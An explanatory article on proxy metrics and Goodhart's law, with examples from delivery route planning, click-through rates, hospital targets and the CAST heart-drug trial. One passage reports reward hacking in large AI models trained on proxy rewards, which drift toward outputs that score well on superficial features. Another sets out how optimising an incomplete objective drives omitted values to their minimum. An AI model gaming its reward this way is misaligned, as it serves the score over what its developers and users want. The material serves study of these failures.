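# When a Proxy Metric Improves and the Outcome Does Not: Route Efficiency, Click-Through Rate and Agreement with Past Decisions

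## What a proxy metric is and why systems are run on them

A proxy metric, or proxy, is a quantity that people measure, and often optimise, in place of the outcome they care about. The outcome is what a system's operator or the people it affects want from it, such as a delivered parcel or a treated patient. A proxy can improve while the outcome stays the same or gets worse.

Delivery companies use software to plan the order of a van's stops. They can compute the route's length before the van leaves the depot, and a shorter route should mean less fuel and a shorter working day. But the companies and their customers want parcels delivered safely and on time, and to do that the driver also has to park, find the right door and carry the boxes upstairs.

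Websites that choose which news stories, videos or advertisements to show people commonly track the click-through rate (CTR), the number of clicks on an item divided by the number of times the site showed it. An item with 30 clicks from 1,000 showings has a CTR of 3%. The sites use CTR as a proxy for whether people found something worth their time.

Other systems judge who should get a loan or bail, or which patients need extra care. Developers often score such a model by how often it reproduces the past decisions of loan officers, judges or doctors. The desired outcome is correct judgments, and agreement with past decisions measures that only where those decisions were correct.

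### Why the outcome itself is seldom used

Designers use proxies because the outcomes they want are often hard to measure directly, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI systems could fail. One difficulty is delay. A click arrives within seconds, while a long investigative article may take months to change how a reader understands a subject, if it ever does. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, point out that click-through rates, monthly customer losses and quarterly earnings are much easier to collect than long-term trends, which have many causes mixed together.

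Cost is another reason to use a proxy. Finding out how many people in a city had a stroke last year would require examining everybody, including those who never saw a doctor, whereas hospital billing records are already in a database. Some outcomes can also be observed only in some cases. A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends them the money, so it doesn't find out whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Finally, people may disagree about what the outcome is. Parents, head teachers and ministers may have different ideas of what makes a good teacher, but they can all read the same test score.

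Software also needs a metric to choose between options that nobody could test individually. A route planner may compare thousands of stop orders before the morning departure, far too many to drive. Machine learning needs a metric even more directly. Thomas and Uminsky cite the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's definition, under which a program learns if its performance at a task, by a stated measure, improves with experience. In deep learning, the training of large neural networks, developers adjust the network's internal numbers to reduce a cost function, a formula that scores its errors. The measure is therefore the target by definition, and Thomas and Uminsky conclude that AI increases the usual risks of optimising metrics. They still do not want to abolish metrics, which help people test hypotheses and look beyond their hunches.

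### Labels, stored data and live experiments

Many proxies enter a system as labels, the recorded answers against which developers train or score a model, such as "repaid" beside an old loan or "spam" beside an old e-mail. Only some labels are plain facts, although the word suggests that all of them are. Thomas and Uminsky recount how the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer looked for the entries in medical records that best predicted a future stroke. An accidental injury, a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy were among the strongest predictors, though none of them made medical sense as a risk factor.

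The explanation is that the model was largely identifying people who use health care a lot. Its labels were billing codes, because the researchers had no direct record of strokes. A code appears only if a person can get medical care, decides to go, receives the right tests and has the diagnosis entered on the chart. Insurance, childcare, time off work and biased diagnosis all affect whether that happens.

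Once developers have labels, they can run an offline evaluation, scoring a system on stored data without letting it act. For example, a team with a new film recommender might hide the last ten films each customer watched last year, have the recommender predict them, and count the correct predictions. This is quick and cheap, and it puts no customer at risk. But it doesn't measure how customers' choices would have changed under the new recommender, because they chose from the films the old one showed them.

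An A/B test does let the system act. The operator assigns users at random to two versions and compares the results. Suppose a news site shows one headline to half its visitors and another to the rest, and finds click-through rates of 3.0% and 3.4%. Because the assignment was random, with enough visitors the site can attribute the difference to the headline. But the test shows only which version scores higher on the metric the site chose. If that metric is click-through rate, a misleading headline can win even when the test is run correctly.

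### From goal to outcome

Several steps lie between what people want and what they get, and each can fail:

goal → definition → measured number → optimised system → outcome

England's hospital targets of the 2000s, which Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood studied in 2006 and Thomas and Uminsky summarise, show how much can go wrong when a goal is turned into a metric. The goal was prompt care for people who came to an emergency department, and "prompt" was defined as a wait of less than four hours. That definition was reasonable, but it left out the quality of the care and every patient elsewhere in the hospital.

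Someone also has to record the metric, and the records may be wrong. According to official figures, hospitals saw 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they were seen that quickly. Patients misremember waits, which may explain some of the 21-percentage-point gap, but probably not all of it.

Hospital staff then optimised for the reported figure. Some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to move staff into the emergency department. Some kept patients waiting outside in ambulances, presumably because their waiting time was not yet being counted. Some put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. Each of these steps could improve the figure, but the patients waiting in ambulances were no better off.

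Software that does the optimising may not reach even the target its developers set. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a theoretical paper on the limits of optimisation in general-purpose AI, argues that a trained system does not fully satisfy its learning objective, and that the objective is at best a proxy for the true goal. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the other. For example, a routing system could find the shortest possible route, and the driver could still meet a closed road or find the customer out.

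### A wrong proxy and a spoiled one

When a metric improves and the outcome does not, the metric was often the wrong proxy from the start, though people tend to suspect that somebody gamed it. Nobody had manipulated the stroke codes to fool a model, for example, but they would have misled the first researcher who treated them as a record of strokes.

A spoiled proxy is a measure that was sound until people or software began to optimise it. Campbell (2011), the reissue of a 1976 paper by the American psychologist Donald T. Campbell, gives an example from Soviet industry. Before planners set numerical production goals, the value, weight or number of the goods a factory made was a useful summary of its productivity. A nail factory would make only its largest nails once weight became the official goal, and only its smallest when the goal was the number of items. Goals based on monetary value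 led factories to tool up for a single product and keep making it, because retooling interrupts production.

The two faults need different checks. Comparing the proxy with the outcome in existing records, where the outcome is available, can expose a wrong proxy before anyone relies on it, but a spoiled proxy passes that check. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, model a case in which the training data are clean, but the people the finished model will judge then alter its inputs, at some cost to themselves. Inspecting the original data would not reveal the problem, because the inputs are altered only after those data are collected.

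*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* states the general point using a proxy M, the value V of the outcome, and policies, which are rules for choosing actions. A positive correlation, Corr(M, V) > 0, in data from some reference setting is limited evidence that M and V tend to rise together there. It does not show that the policy with the highest expected M also has the highest expected V. Suppose three delivery plans score 1, 2 and 3 on the proxy and 1, 3 and 2 on the outcome. The correlation is +0.5, but the plan with the highest proxy score does not have the best outcome. The paper concludes that a proxy needs validation under the selection pressures it will face. It adds that not every proxy becomes harmful and that stronger optimisation does not always make things worse.

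In the three-plan example nobody cheated and nothing changed, so the line between wrong and spoiled is not perfectly sharp. In a real case, developers train large AI models on a proxy reward, a score that they build from human ratings, ratings by other AI systems or automatic checks. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high score goes with genuine quality early in training. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's own training data, where superficial features dominate the score. The scoring errors may have been present from the start, but they did little harm until training steered the model towards those outputs.

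It seems most useful to call such a proxy spoiled, because it tracked quality across the outputs the model produced before optimisation pressure grew. Optimisation pressure is how hard a system or its operators select for high proxy values. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divide such breakdowns more finely, into four kinds.

### Where the idea comes from

Goodhart's law, the best-known statement about proxies that fail when used as targets, began as a joke about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks started to steer the amount of money in the economy to control inflation. Of the several ways to measure that amount, each country chose the one with the most stable past relationship to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In an encyclopedia entry that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart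 grants that the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 would have weakened them anyway. But he found it remarkable that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. A measure chosen for its past record can be expected to do somewhat worse later, because part of a good record is luck, but luck alone would not make the chosen measures do worse than the rest.

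Goodhart told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975 that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. He describes this as a humorous remark based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Radix UK's *Big data* reports an interview in which he says he is better known for it than for hundreds of more serious articles. He later treated the idea seriously in Goodhart (2006), which considers whether Goodhart's law helps to explain the inflation record of Europe's monetary union.

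The encyclopedia entry also offers an explanation. People who are held to a target have a reason to change their behaviour to meet it. The authorities who set the target also want to report success, so they may overlook manipulation when they see it.

Campbell reached a similar conclusion from the study of social programmes. The more people use a social indicator to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. He goes further than Goodhart by claiming that the activity suffers as well as the measure. One of his examples is the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes that police solve. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick had found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, many of which he had probably not committed. These confessions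 raised the clearance rate but made the outcomes less just.

Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but one of his comparisons comes closer to a test. In Chicago, voting had elaborate safeguards and the census had few, yet people distrusted the vote counts and widely trusted the census. Campbell thought this was because votes had always decided jobs, money and power, whereas politicians had made no use of the census until recently. He also thought the census and the cost-of-living index seemed relatively immune to distortion, and he wanted researchers to study why. Because versions of Campbell's law go back to 1969, Jeff Rodamar has argued that Campbell, not Goodhart, stated it first.

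The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." It appears in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her article on the auditing of British universities, and adapts a line by Keith Hoskin. Her version is catchier than Goodhart's but also more absolute, since he described only a tendency.

In "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" (1975), the management scholar Steven Kerr criticised organisations that hope for one kind of behaviour but reward another, for example through pay and promotion. Boettger and Greer replied in "On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B" (1994) that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a seemingly inconsistent reward can then be sensible. A gap between a metric and a mission statement is therefore not necessarily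 a fault in the metric, because the mission statement may not list everything the organisation has to do.

Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler showed in 2012 that managers can lose sight of the difference between a measure and the goal it stands for, though all these accounts allow that people know it. They coined the term surrogation for treating the measure as if it were the goal. The managers they studied tended to maximise the measure even when doing so worked against the strategy behind it. Performance pay made surrogation worse, but it persisted when the researchers removed the incentive. Paying managers on several measures of the strategy instead of one reduced it. Later work by Paul Black and colleagues found that giving managers a measure was enough to cause it.

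The usual example from business is the American bank Wells Fargo. It measured long-term customer relationships by cross-selling, the sale of further products to existing customers, and pressed its employees hard to raise the figure. Thomas and Uminsky report that employees then opened 3.5 million fraudulent deposit and credit card accounts without customers' consent. Surrogation may describe the executives who read the cross-selling figures as evidence of loyal customers, but it hardly describes the employees, who must have known that no customer had asked for these accounts.

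## How a proxy and its outcome come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a proxy can lose its connection with the outcome. Part of a high score may be luck (regressional), or the search for high scores may lead to unfamiliar conditions (extremal). Acting on the proxy may break its link with the outcome (causal), and other people may have their own reasons to push the score up (adversarial). Several of these often happen at once.

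Regressional and extremal failures can result from selection alone, that is, from picking high-scoring options among those that already exist. Causal failures start when somebody intervenes to change the score.

### Regressional: part of a high score is luck

Let M be the proxy, V the value of the outcome and e the measurement error, and suppose that

M = V + e

V and e are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). If someone picks the option with the highest M out of 1,000, its M will average about 4.6 and its V about 2.3.

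V is half of M because V and e vary by the same amount, so on average each contributes half of any given total. The winning option is partly good and partly lucky. The best V among the 1,000 options is about 3.2 on average, which the chooser would get only with a perfect measure. The pattern continues as the search gets larger:

| Options searched | M of the winner | V of the winner | Best V available |
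|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The gap between M and V grows, but V keeps rising too. This noise disappoints people who expected V to match the score, but it does no harm, since a random choice would have an expected V of zero. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

A news site that tries 1,000 headlines and keeps the one with the highest click-through rate should expect that rate to drop the following week, even if readers' tastes haven't changed. The site can correct for this by shrinking the winning rate towards the average. Shrinking all the rates can also change which headline wins if some rates are noisier than others. Without shrinking, a headline shown 50 times can easily beat one shown 50,000 times, because a few lucky clicks can raise its rate a lot.

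### Extremal: high scores lie outside familiar conditions

Now remove the noise and let the outcome depend on the proxy exactly:

V = M − 0.1M²

V rises with M at first, peaks at 2.5 when M = 5, falls back to zero at M = 10, and is negative beyond that.

Suppose all the historical data come from cases where M was between 0 and 1. The squared term is tiny there, so the relationship looks like a straight line. If the cases are spread evenly over that range, the correlation between M and V is above 0.999. An analyst who fitted a straight line to these data would predict a V of about 9 at M = 10, where the true value is zero. More data from the same range would barely improve this prediction.

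Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of extremal failure model insufficiency, since a better model of the same relationship would have avoided it. They distinguish it from a change in regime, where the relationship itself is different in the new conditions. Their example is wind speed, which depends on height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. Someone who learned the low-altitude relationship perfectly could still be wrong higher up. Careful statistics may reveal a slight curve in existing data, but detecting a change in regime requires observations from the new regime.

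### Causal: changing the proxy changes what it means

A thermometer reading is a good proxy for whether somebody has an infection. A drug that brings down the fever improves the reading but may leave the infection as it was, and dipping the thermometer in cold water improves the reading without doing anything to the patient. The correlation between readings and infections was real in both cases, but it doesn't hold for readings that somebody has lowered in these ways.

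Manheim and Garrabrant call the fever type an intermediary intervention, because it acts on a link in the chain between outcome and metric. They call the cold water type metric manipulation. In a third type, someone acts on a shared cause of both outcome and metric. Suppose pupils' scores on two tests are correlated partly because some pupils are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, that difference between pupils shrinks, and a score on one test predicts the score on the other less well. The pupils may still be better off, but further selection by the same score is less useful.

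In medicine, a surrogate is a short-term measure that stands in for a long-term outcome. Causal failure can produce what *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) calls the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. Knowing the direction of the first two relationships is therefore not enough to predict whether the treatment will improve or worsen the outcome.

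A small model shows how this is possible. Let H be a person's natural level of the proxy, and let T be 1 for people who get the treatment and 0 for everybody else:

M = H + T

V = M − 2T

Among untreated people, the outcome V equals the proxy M. The treatment raises each person's M by 1 but lowers their V by 1, because it has a harmful effect that doesn't pass through the proxy. Among treated people, V therefore equals M − 2. V and M are perfectly correlated within each group, so a researcher would have to compare V between the groups to find the harm.

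### The heart-drug trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a real and deadly example. Some heart attack survivors later have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and these survivors are at higher risk of sudden death. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats. Before the trial, nobody had established that the drugs also prevented deaths, though it was reasonable to hope that they would.

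According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), researchers first gave 2,309 patients one or more of three drugs to see whether the extra beats would subside. The beats subsided in 1,727 patients (75%), whom the researchers then randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo. This design makes the result unusually clear, because a drug had already improved the proxy in every patient compared.

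After an average of 10 months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The risk of death was about 2.5 times as high with the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, which the treatment was supposed to prevent, were 3.6 times as common. The researchers stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991), a medical news service, gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

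The trial did not establish how the drugs caused the extra deaths. It also studied only patients who had recently had a heart attack and had few or no symptoms. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, supports the official warning against flecainide for patients with a previous heart attack and a weakened heart. But it argues that doctors later extended the result to other heart conditions without direct evidence. A proxy's failure in one population is a reason to test it in others, where the result may differ.

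### Three ways to get the paradox

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarises three questions that the statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging whether a surrogate might mislead. One is whether the treatment could harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as happens in the model with H and T. Another is whether the association between surrogate and outcome could come from some other factor that affects both. For instance, extra heartbeats might partly be a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them would then not repair the damage.

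VanderWeele also asks whether the treatment might change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcomes depend on it. Suppose a treatment raises M by 3 points in half the population, but M has no effect on these people's outcomes. In the other half, the treatment lowers M by 1 point, and each point of M raises V by 2 points. On average, the treatment raises M by 1 point, and a point of M raises V by 1 point. But the treatment leaves V unchanged in the first half and lowers it by 2 points in the second, so its average effect on V is −1 point.

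Answering "probably not" to all three questions justifies more confidence in a surrogate. But the answers are still judgments based on what people already know about the treatment, and before CAST a cardiologist could have answered "probably not" in good faith.

### Adversarial: other people respond to the measure

People are often scored by proxies, and they can find out how the scoring works. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who wanted to improve her own performance rating and was caught in 1989 after giving her pupils the answers to a statewide test. Their scores rose, but they had learned nothing more about the subjects tested.

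Suppose that M = V + g, where g is the number of points a person gains by gaming the measure. If everyone gains the same amount, the scores inflate but the ranking stays correct. If some people gain more than others, g disturbs the ranking much as random error does. But g also grows with the rewards for a high score, while ordinary measurement error usually does not, so a proxy that passed its early checks can become less accurate once a bonus depends on it.

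Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two situations. In one, which they call a cobra effect, the person in charge creates the problem by offering a reward. The name comes from a story, which they treat as possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people started breeding live ones.

In the other situation, someone with their own goal exploits an existing selection process. Suppose a city scores bids for a contract by their real quality plus the polish of the document, and a supplier wants a high profit margin. The supplier drafts many bids and submits those with the highest product of margin and polish. This product can be high because both numbers are high or because both are strongly negative, so by itself it is a poor guide to the supplier's profit. But the city's scoring does half of the supplier's selecting by rejecting the badly presented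 bids, so the bids that survive tend to be polished and expensive.

### Goals that the proxy leaves out

A proxy that covers only part of what matters can also fail, even when everyone is honest and the measurement is exact. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's standard economic model of this problem, an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Opponents of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, for example, argued that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to speak and write well.

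In the model, the employer pays a fixed wage plus an amount α for each unit of measured performance. With a single performance measure, the combined gain to employer and worker is

B(t) − C(t) − ½rα²σ²

where B(t) is the benefit from the worker's efforts t, C(t) is what those efforts cost the worker, r is how much the worker dislikes risk, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. The last term is the cost of making somebody's pay depend on luck. If the job consisted of one task, the employer would weigh that cost against the extra effort that a bonus brings.

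When a job involves several tasks, a bonus also affects how the worker divides attention among them. Suppose that a teacher has 40 hours a week and finds all kinds of teaching equally tiring. If only test scores earn a bonus, each hour moved from class discussion to test practice raises the teacher's pay without making the work more tiring. Even a small bonus is therefore enough to make the teacher spend all 40 hours on test practice. Under a fixed wage, the teacher has no financial reason to favour either task and can divide the time sensibly.

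Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer has a good, objective measure of some of the work. More generally, the case for rewarding one task gets weaker as competing tasks get harder to measure. This assumes the tasks draw on the same limited effort, and a fixed wage is attractive only if people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

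They also propose redesigning the jobs as an alternative to abandoning the measure. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and pay only the first worker by results. The model fits some familiar arrangements, such as a publication paying a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a salary. These arrangements are weak evidence for the model, though, because other explanations would fit them too.

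### What happens when software optimises an incomplete objective

Software has to divide limited resources, such as the space on a screen. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a system whose designers care about several attributes but give it an objective that includes only some of them.

Their example is a content platform whose total value is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because users' attention and space in the interface are limited, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

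In an illustrative example, the platform starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total value of 16. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, all four attributes reach 5 and total value reaches its maximum of 20. But the proxy is only at 10 and can still rise, so the system keeps shifting resources until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and diversity and well-being are zero. By then the proxy has risen from 2 to 14.1, and total value has fallen to 14.1, below where it started.

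Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results. First, if the optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out ends at its minimum. Second, under certain conditions, total value eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the designers chose for the proxy.

The result depends on these conditions. More of each attribute must always be better and must always use up more of a shared resource. Pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to an impossible or undesirable state, which the paper expresses by requiring certain sets to be compact. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere, and the optimisation must continue without limit.

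Optimising an incomplete proxy can do more good than harm if the omitted attributes can't fall very far. If the platform had started with all four attributes at 1, the same optimisation would have raised total value from 4 to 14.1, out of a possible 20. The theorem also concerns the long run, and it gives no general estimate of how soon the decline begins.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is for the system to hold all the omitted attributes constant, so that every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. This is hard when nobody has a full list of those attributes. The second is for people to keep revising the objective so that it always contains the attributes that currently matter most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works if the system doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. Companies do roughly the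 same thing when they add a new metric after complaints about the old one, though they may notice the complaints late.

### When stronger selection is harmless and when it is not

In the regressional model, selecting harder always helped. That depended on the error being normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Some quantities, such as wealth, have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution.

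Suppose that the true value V of each option is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the proxy M equals V except in 1 case in 1,000, where a fault adds between 10 and 1,000 points to M. Among 10 options, the one with the highest M will almost always be free of faults, and its expected V is about 0.9. Among 10,000 options, it will almost certainly be the one with the largest fault, and its expected V is about 0.5, no better than a random pick. A route planner could fail in this way if its map contained a few bridges that don't exist. The more routes it compared, the more likely it would be to choose one that crosses such a bridge.

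El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove results of this kind for M = V + e, with V and e independent. They follow the correlation between M and V among the top-scoring options as the selection becomes stricter:

- If V and e are both normal, the correlation falls towards zero, but extremely slowly.
- If V is bounded and e is exponential, a distribution with a somewhat thicker tail than the normal, V rises and then levels off.
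- If V is bounded and e follows a power law, a distribution with a heavy tail, V rises at first and then drops back to the level of a random choice. The correlation among top scorers becomes negative along the way.
- If both follow power laws, the thicker tail decides. When it belongs to V, extreme scores mostly reflect real value and M is an excellent guide.

For the harmful cases, they suggest a rough limit on how selective one can safely be. With a correlation of 0.9 between M and V across all options, selecting more strictly than the top 49% may be counterproductive, and with 0.99 the limit is the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. These limits depend on the tails. With normal error and a correlation of 0.99, their approximation implies that one could select about 1 option in 50 billion before the correlation among the selected options weakened much.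 In their example with two power laws, problems began only at much stricter selection than the rough limit suggests.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the outcome. They call the effect benign if the correlation among top scorers tends to zero but V still approaches its maximum. It is weak if the average V stays below some level short of the maximum, and strong if V falls to its minimum. The earlier paper used "strong" for a negative correlation among top scorers, so a bounded V with power-law error is strong in the 2024 paper's terms but weak in the 2025 paper's.

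When V and e are both normal and V varies more than e, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the effect is benign even if the two are correlated. If a is the variance of V, b the variance of e and c their covariance, then the average V among options with M above a high threshold m is approximately

m(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

For example, if a = 2 and b = 1, V is about two-thirds of m when the error is unrelated to the outcome. When c = 1, V drops to 0.6 of m because good options then also tend to be overrated.

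They also construct a case with a strong effect, in which V is never negative, e has a heavy tail, and the worst options tend to have the largest errors. Selecting for a high M then favours options with large errors and low V, so the average V falls towards zero. V falls faster in this example when the error has a lighter tail, whereas a heavier tail makes things worse when the error is independent of the outcome. A designer who knows only how heavy the tail is therefore can't tell how bad the effect will be.

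El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already described a severe case of dependence between the error and V. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of V, yet the expected V falls without limit as selection gets stricter, because the error's tail is thickest for the worst options. An operator who checked only the error's average and variance would not detect the problem.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation of a recommender system is closer to practice, though they say such a simple example is not compelling evidence about real systems. Each algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen, and the offline test underestimates that drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, test scores and true scores had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the best test score had a true score of 986, when the best available was 56,539.

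These papers don't establish how common heavy-tailed errors are in the metrics that companies use. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of this, and until someone does them, an operator can't use the theorems to determine whether a particular metric is dangerous.

### What each mechanism looks like in data

| Mechanism | Typical sign | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Winners do worse than their scores promised, but better than average | Measure the winners again with fresh data |
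| Extremal | The outcome levels off or falls at scores that were rare in the old data | Plot the outcome against the proxy at the high end |
| Causal | An intervention raises the proxy but not the outcome, though the two are still correlated | Compare outcomes in a randomised trial |
| Adversarial | Scores jump after people learn of the target, or bunch just past a threshold | Compare reported scores with an independent audit |
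| Omitted goal | The proxy improves while something outside it gets worse | Measure what competes with the proxy for time, money or space |
| Heavy-tailed error | A few scores are far above the rest | Inspect the top scorers by hand |

Real data usually fit more than one row of the table. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a content-ranking system whose click-through rate rose while retention and users' trust gradually fell. The team took several weeks to notice, partly because other teams tracked the long-term figures, and less often. The account comes from one independent researcher, who does not name the system or publish its data.

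Even if the account is accurate, the same curves could come from an objective that left out trust, from publishers who learned to write for the ranking, or from users whose habits the system had changed. To tell these apart, the team could show a random group of users a ranking that gives less weight to clicks, and check separately whether publishers had changed what they submitted.

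## Route efficiency: the shortest plan and the delivery day

Most route planners solve some version of the travelling salesman problem (TSP), which Sun and Arslan (2024) define as finding the shortest tour that visits every point in a network. In parcel delivery the points are the customers, and the tour starts and ends at the depot.

The planner needs a matrix of travel times, which lists the expected drive between every pair of places. This invented example has a depot and three customers, with times in minutes:

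| | Depot | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | – | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| A | 5 | – | 4 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 4 | – | 10 |
| C | 12 | 7 | 10 | – |

A driver who always goes to the nearest remaining customer visits A, B and C in that order and returns to the depot after 5 + 4 + 10 + 12 = 31 minutes. The shortest tour visits A, C and then B, and takes 5 + 7 + 10 + 6 = 28 minutes. B is only four minutes from A, but leaving it until last saves time because it is close to the depot.

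In general, the planner minimises

Σ cᵢⱼ yᵢⱼ

where cᵢⱼ is the travel time from place i to place j, and yᵢⱼ is 1 if the van drives directly from i to j and 0 if it does not. The van has to enter and leave every place exactly once, and the drives have to form one route instead of several separate loops. There are 6 possible orders for three customers and about 3.6 million for ten. For 120 customers the number of orders has 199 digits, so no computer can check them one by one. Planners use methods that rule out huge groups of orders at once, or they settle for a route that is very good but perhaps not the best.

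Phillips and Li (2018), in *Route Plan Deviations in Last-Mile Delivery*, estimate that cutting just one mile from the parcel company UPS's average route is worth $50 million a year.

### What the sum leaves out

The route with the least driving also gives the shortest day if loading, parking, walking and waiting at the door take the same time in every possible order. For instance, if each handover takes two minutes, 120 stops add 240 minutes to every route. Leaving these tasks out of the sum matters when one plan makes the stops quicker than another.

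Here is an invented example with 120 stops:

| | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 180 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Parking and walking | 120 × 1.5 = 180 minutes | 120 × 1 = 120 minutes |
| Total | 360 minutes | 320 minutes |

Plan X takes 20 minutes less driving than Plan Y, but Plan Y finishes 40 minutes earlier. Y might let the driver serve several doors from one parking space, or finish one side of a busy road before crossing it. The 20 minutes of extra driving comes to only 10 seconds per stop, so Y finishes first if it saves just over 10 seconds of parking and walking per stop. A company that compared the plans by driving time alone would choose X and report a 10% saving.

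In some cities, parking takes far longer than in this example. *Does Parking Matter?* (Reed, Campbell and Thomas, 2021) cites studies in which delivery drivers spent an average of 5.8 minutes looking for each parking space in Seattle and 24 minutes in New York. Research on delivery routes has largely ignored the time spent searching for parking, and companies often leave drivers to decide where to park and when to walk.

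Reed and her colleagues' model adds the expected time spent looking for parking to every drive. It also lets the driver park once, deliver to several customers on foot, return to the van for more parcels and set off on foot again. With Seattle's average search time included, a one-minute drive to the next customer takes 6.8 minutes, so a four-minute walk there and back would be quicker. In computer experiments, the model's routes were better than those from industry practice and earlier models, especially where parking took longest.

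For customers on a regular grid, they also identified conditions under which the ordinary TSP route, with a stop to park at each customer, is still optimal even when parking is taken into account. Driving time may therefore be a good proxy in a suburb where every house has a driveway but a poor one in the centre of the same city.

Drivers can avoid the search by parking illegally. *ParkSense* (2026), a paper on software for finding parking spaces, cites an estimate that about 60% of delivery drivers do this when they find no legal space, and puts UPS's parking fines for 2019 at $23 million. A planner that counts only driving time leaves out these fines and the effect on cyclists, who have to swerve around the parked vans.

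Customers' habits matter too. Arikan and Witt, in *Courier-oriented route optimization for last-mile delivery at Deutsche Post*, explain that experienced couriers know when to visit particular businesses and which neighbours will take a parcel at what time. If the planner sends a van past an office before it opens, the driver has to come back later or record a failed delivery. *Service-Oriented Considerate Routing*, which analyses data from a company that delivers chilled goods, found that travel distance alone did not predict delivery times accurately, and that adding information about the courier and the workload improved the predictions.

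The order of stops also affects loading. At DPD Ireland, a parcel company, warehouse staff began to lay out parcels in the planned order, and managers say this saved each driver about 40 minutes a day at the depot. *The Intersection of Technology and People*, which reports their account, is a customer story published by CARTO, the firm that supplied the routing software, so it is not independent evidence. But the saving is plausible, and a driver who visited the stops in a different order would lose part of it searching the van for parcels.

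### How often drivers leave the plan

In *Learning from Route Plan Deviation in Last-Mile Delivery*, Li and Phillips (2018) studied a year of deliveries by a large soft-drink company in the United States and Mexico. Their earlier poster describes 878 routes with an average of 15 stops. Crews had driven each route about 82 times. The company's software minimised travel distance and time. Crews received the planned order at the start of the route and no instructions after that.

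The students measured deviation as the share of planned stop-to-stop links that the crew did not drive. Swapping two neighbouring stops on a 15-stop route breaks 3 of its 16 links, or 19%. In the early results, crews who deviated left out more than 60% of the planned links, so they changed much more than the order of two stops.

Sources differ on how often drivers deviate from the plan. The poster reports deviations on one route in four, with a significant effect on distance, while Dieter, Caron and Schryen, in *Integrating driver behavior into last-mile delivery routing*, cite the finished study as showing that drivers did not follow the plan in three out of four deliveries. The lower figure may count only deviations that changed the distance substantially.

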